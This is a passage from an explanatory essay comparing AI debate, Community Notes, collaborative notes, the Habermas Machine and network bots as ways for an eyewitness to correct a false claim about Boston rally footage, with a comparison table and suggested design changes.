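Conversation alone may not be enough to make a model useful in a group. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate and then discussed it with two models, each defending one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

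### What an objector could have done in Boston

To compare these arrangements, suppose someone who was on the Common that Saturday wanted to correct the claim that the Boston footage was from 2017.

| Arrangement | What the eyewitness could do | Who decides whether it changes the outcome | What others have already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | As the judge, question both sides; otherwise nothing | The judge | The two possible answers, and the models that defend them |
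| Community Notes | Rate the draft note unhelpful, or write another | Raters who usually disagree | The scoring formula and, increasingly, the drafts |
| Collaborative notes | Suggest a correction as well | The model, then the raters | How readily the model accepts suggestions |
| Habermas Machine | Criticise the group's draft statement | The model, then the group | The question and the members of the group |
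| Bot in a network | Give a different account alongside the bot's | Each reader separately | What the bot treats as true |

An objection can have the widest effect in Community Notes, because ratings there change what every reader of a post sees. In the real dispute, the false draft never won approval, but the eyewitness would have needed enough other people to rate the note, including some who usually disagreed with them. The formula also doesn't account for how a rater knows that a note is wrong, so a rating from someone who was at the rally counts no more than a careless one from someone with the same rating history. What the eyewitness saw can affect the result only if they write a note that persuades others.

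Debate makes better use of reasons, since a judge can ask where the 2017 crowd stood and compare the answers. But the verdict binds nobody else, and an eyewitness who is not the judge has no part in it. Mediation lets everyone in the group contribute, but it works better for questions of value than for questions of fact. If three members think the clip is old and two know it is new, the statement all five can endorse may leave out the date.

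Some of these limits come from the particular designs and would be fairly easy to change. A developer could let people reply to a bot in public, so that the bot's next reader would see the reply. X could show raters a short debate between two models before they vote on a note. Either change would give the eyewitness's evidence a better chance of being heard, but would also mean more reading for volunteers who already leave most notes without enough ratings.
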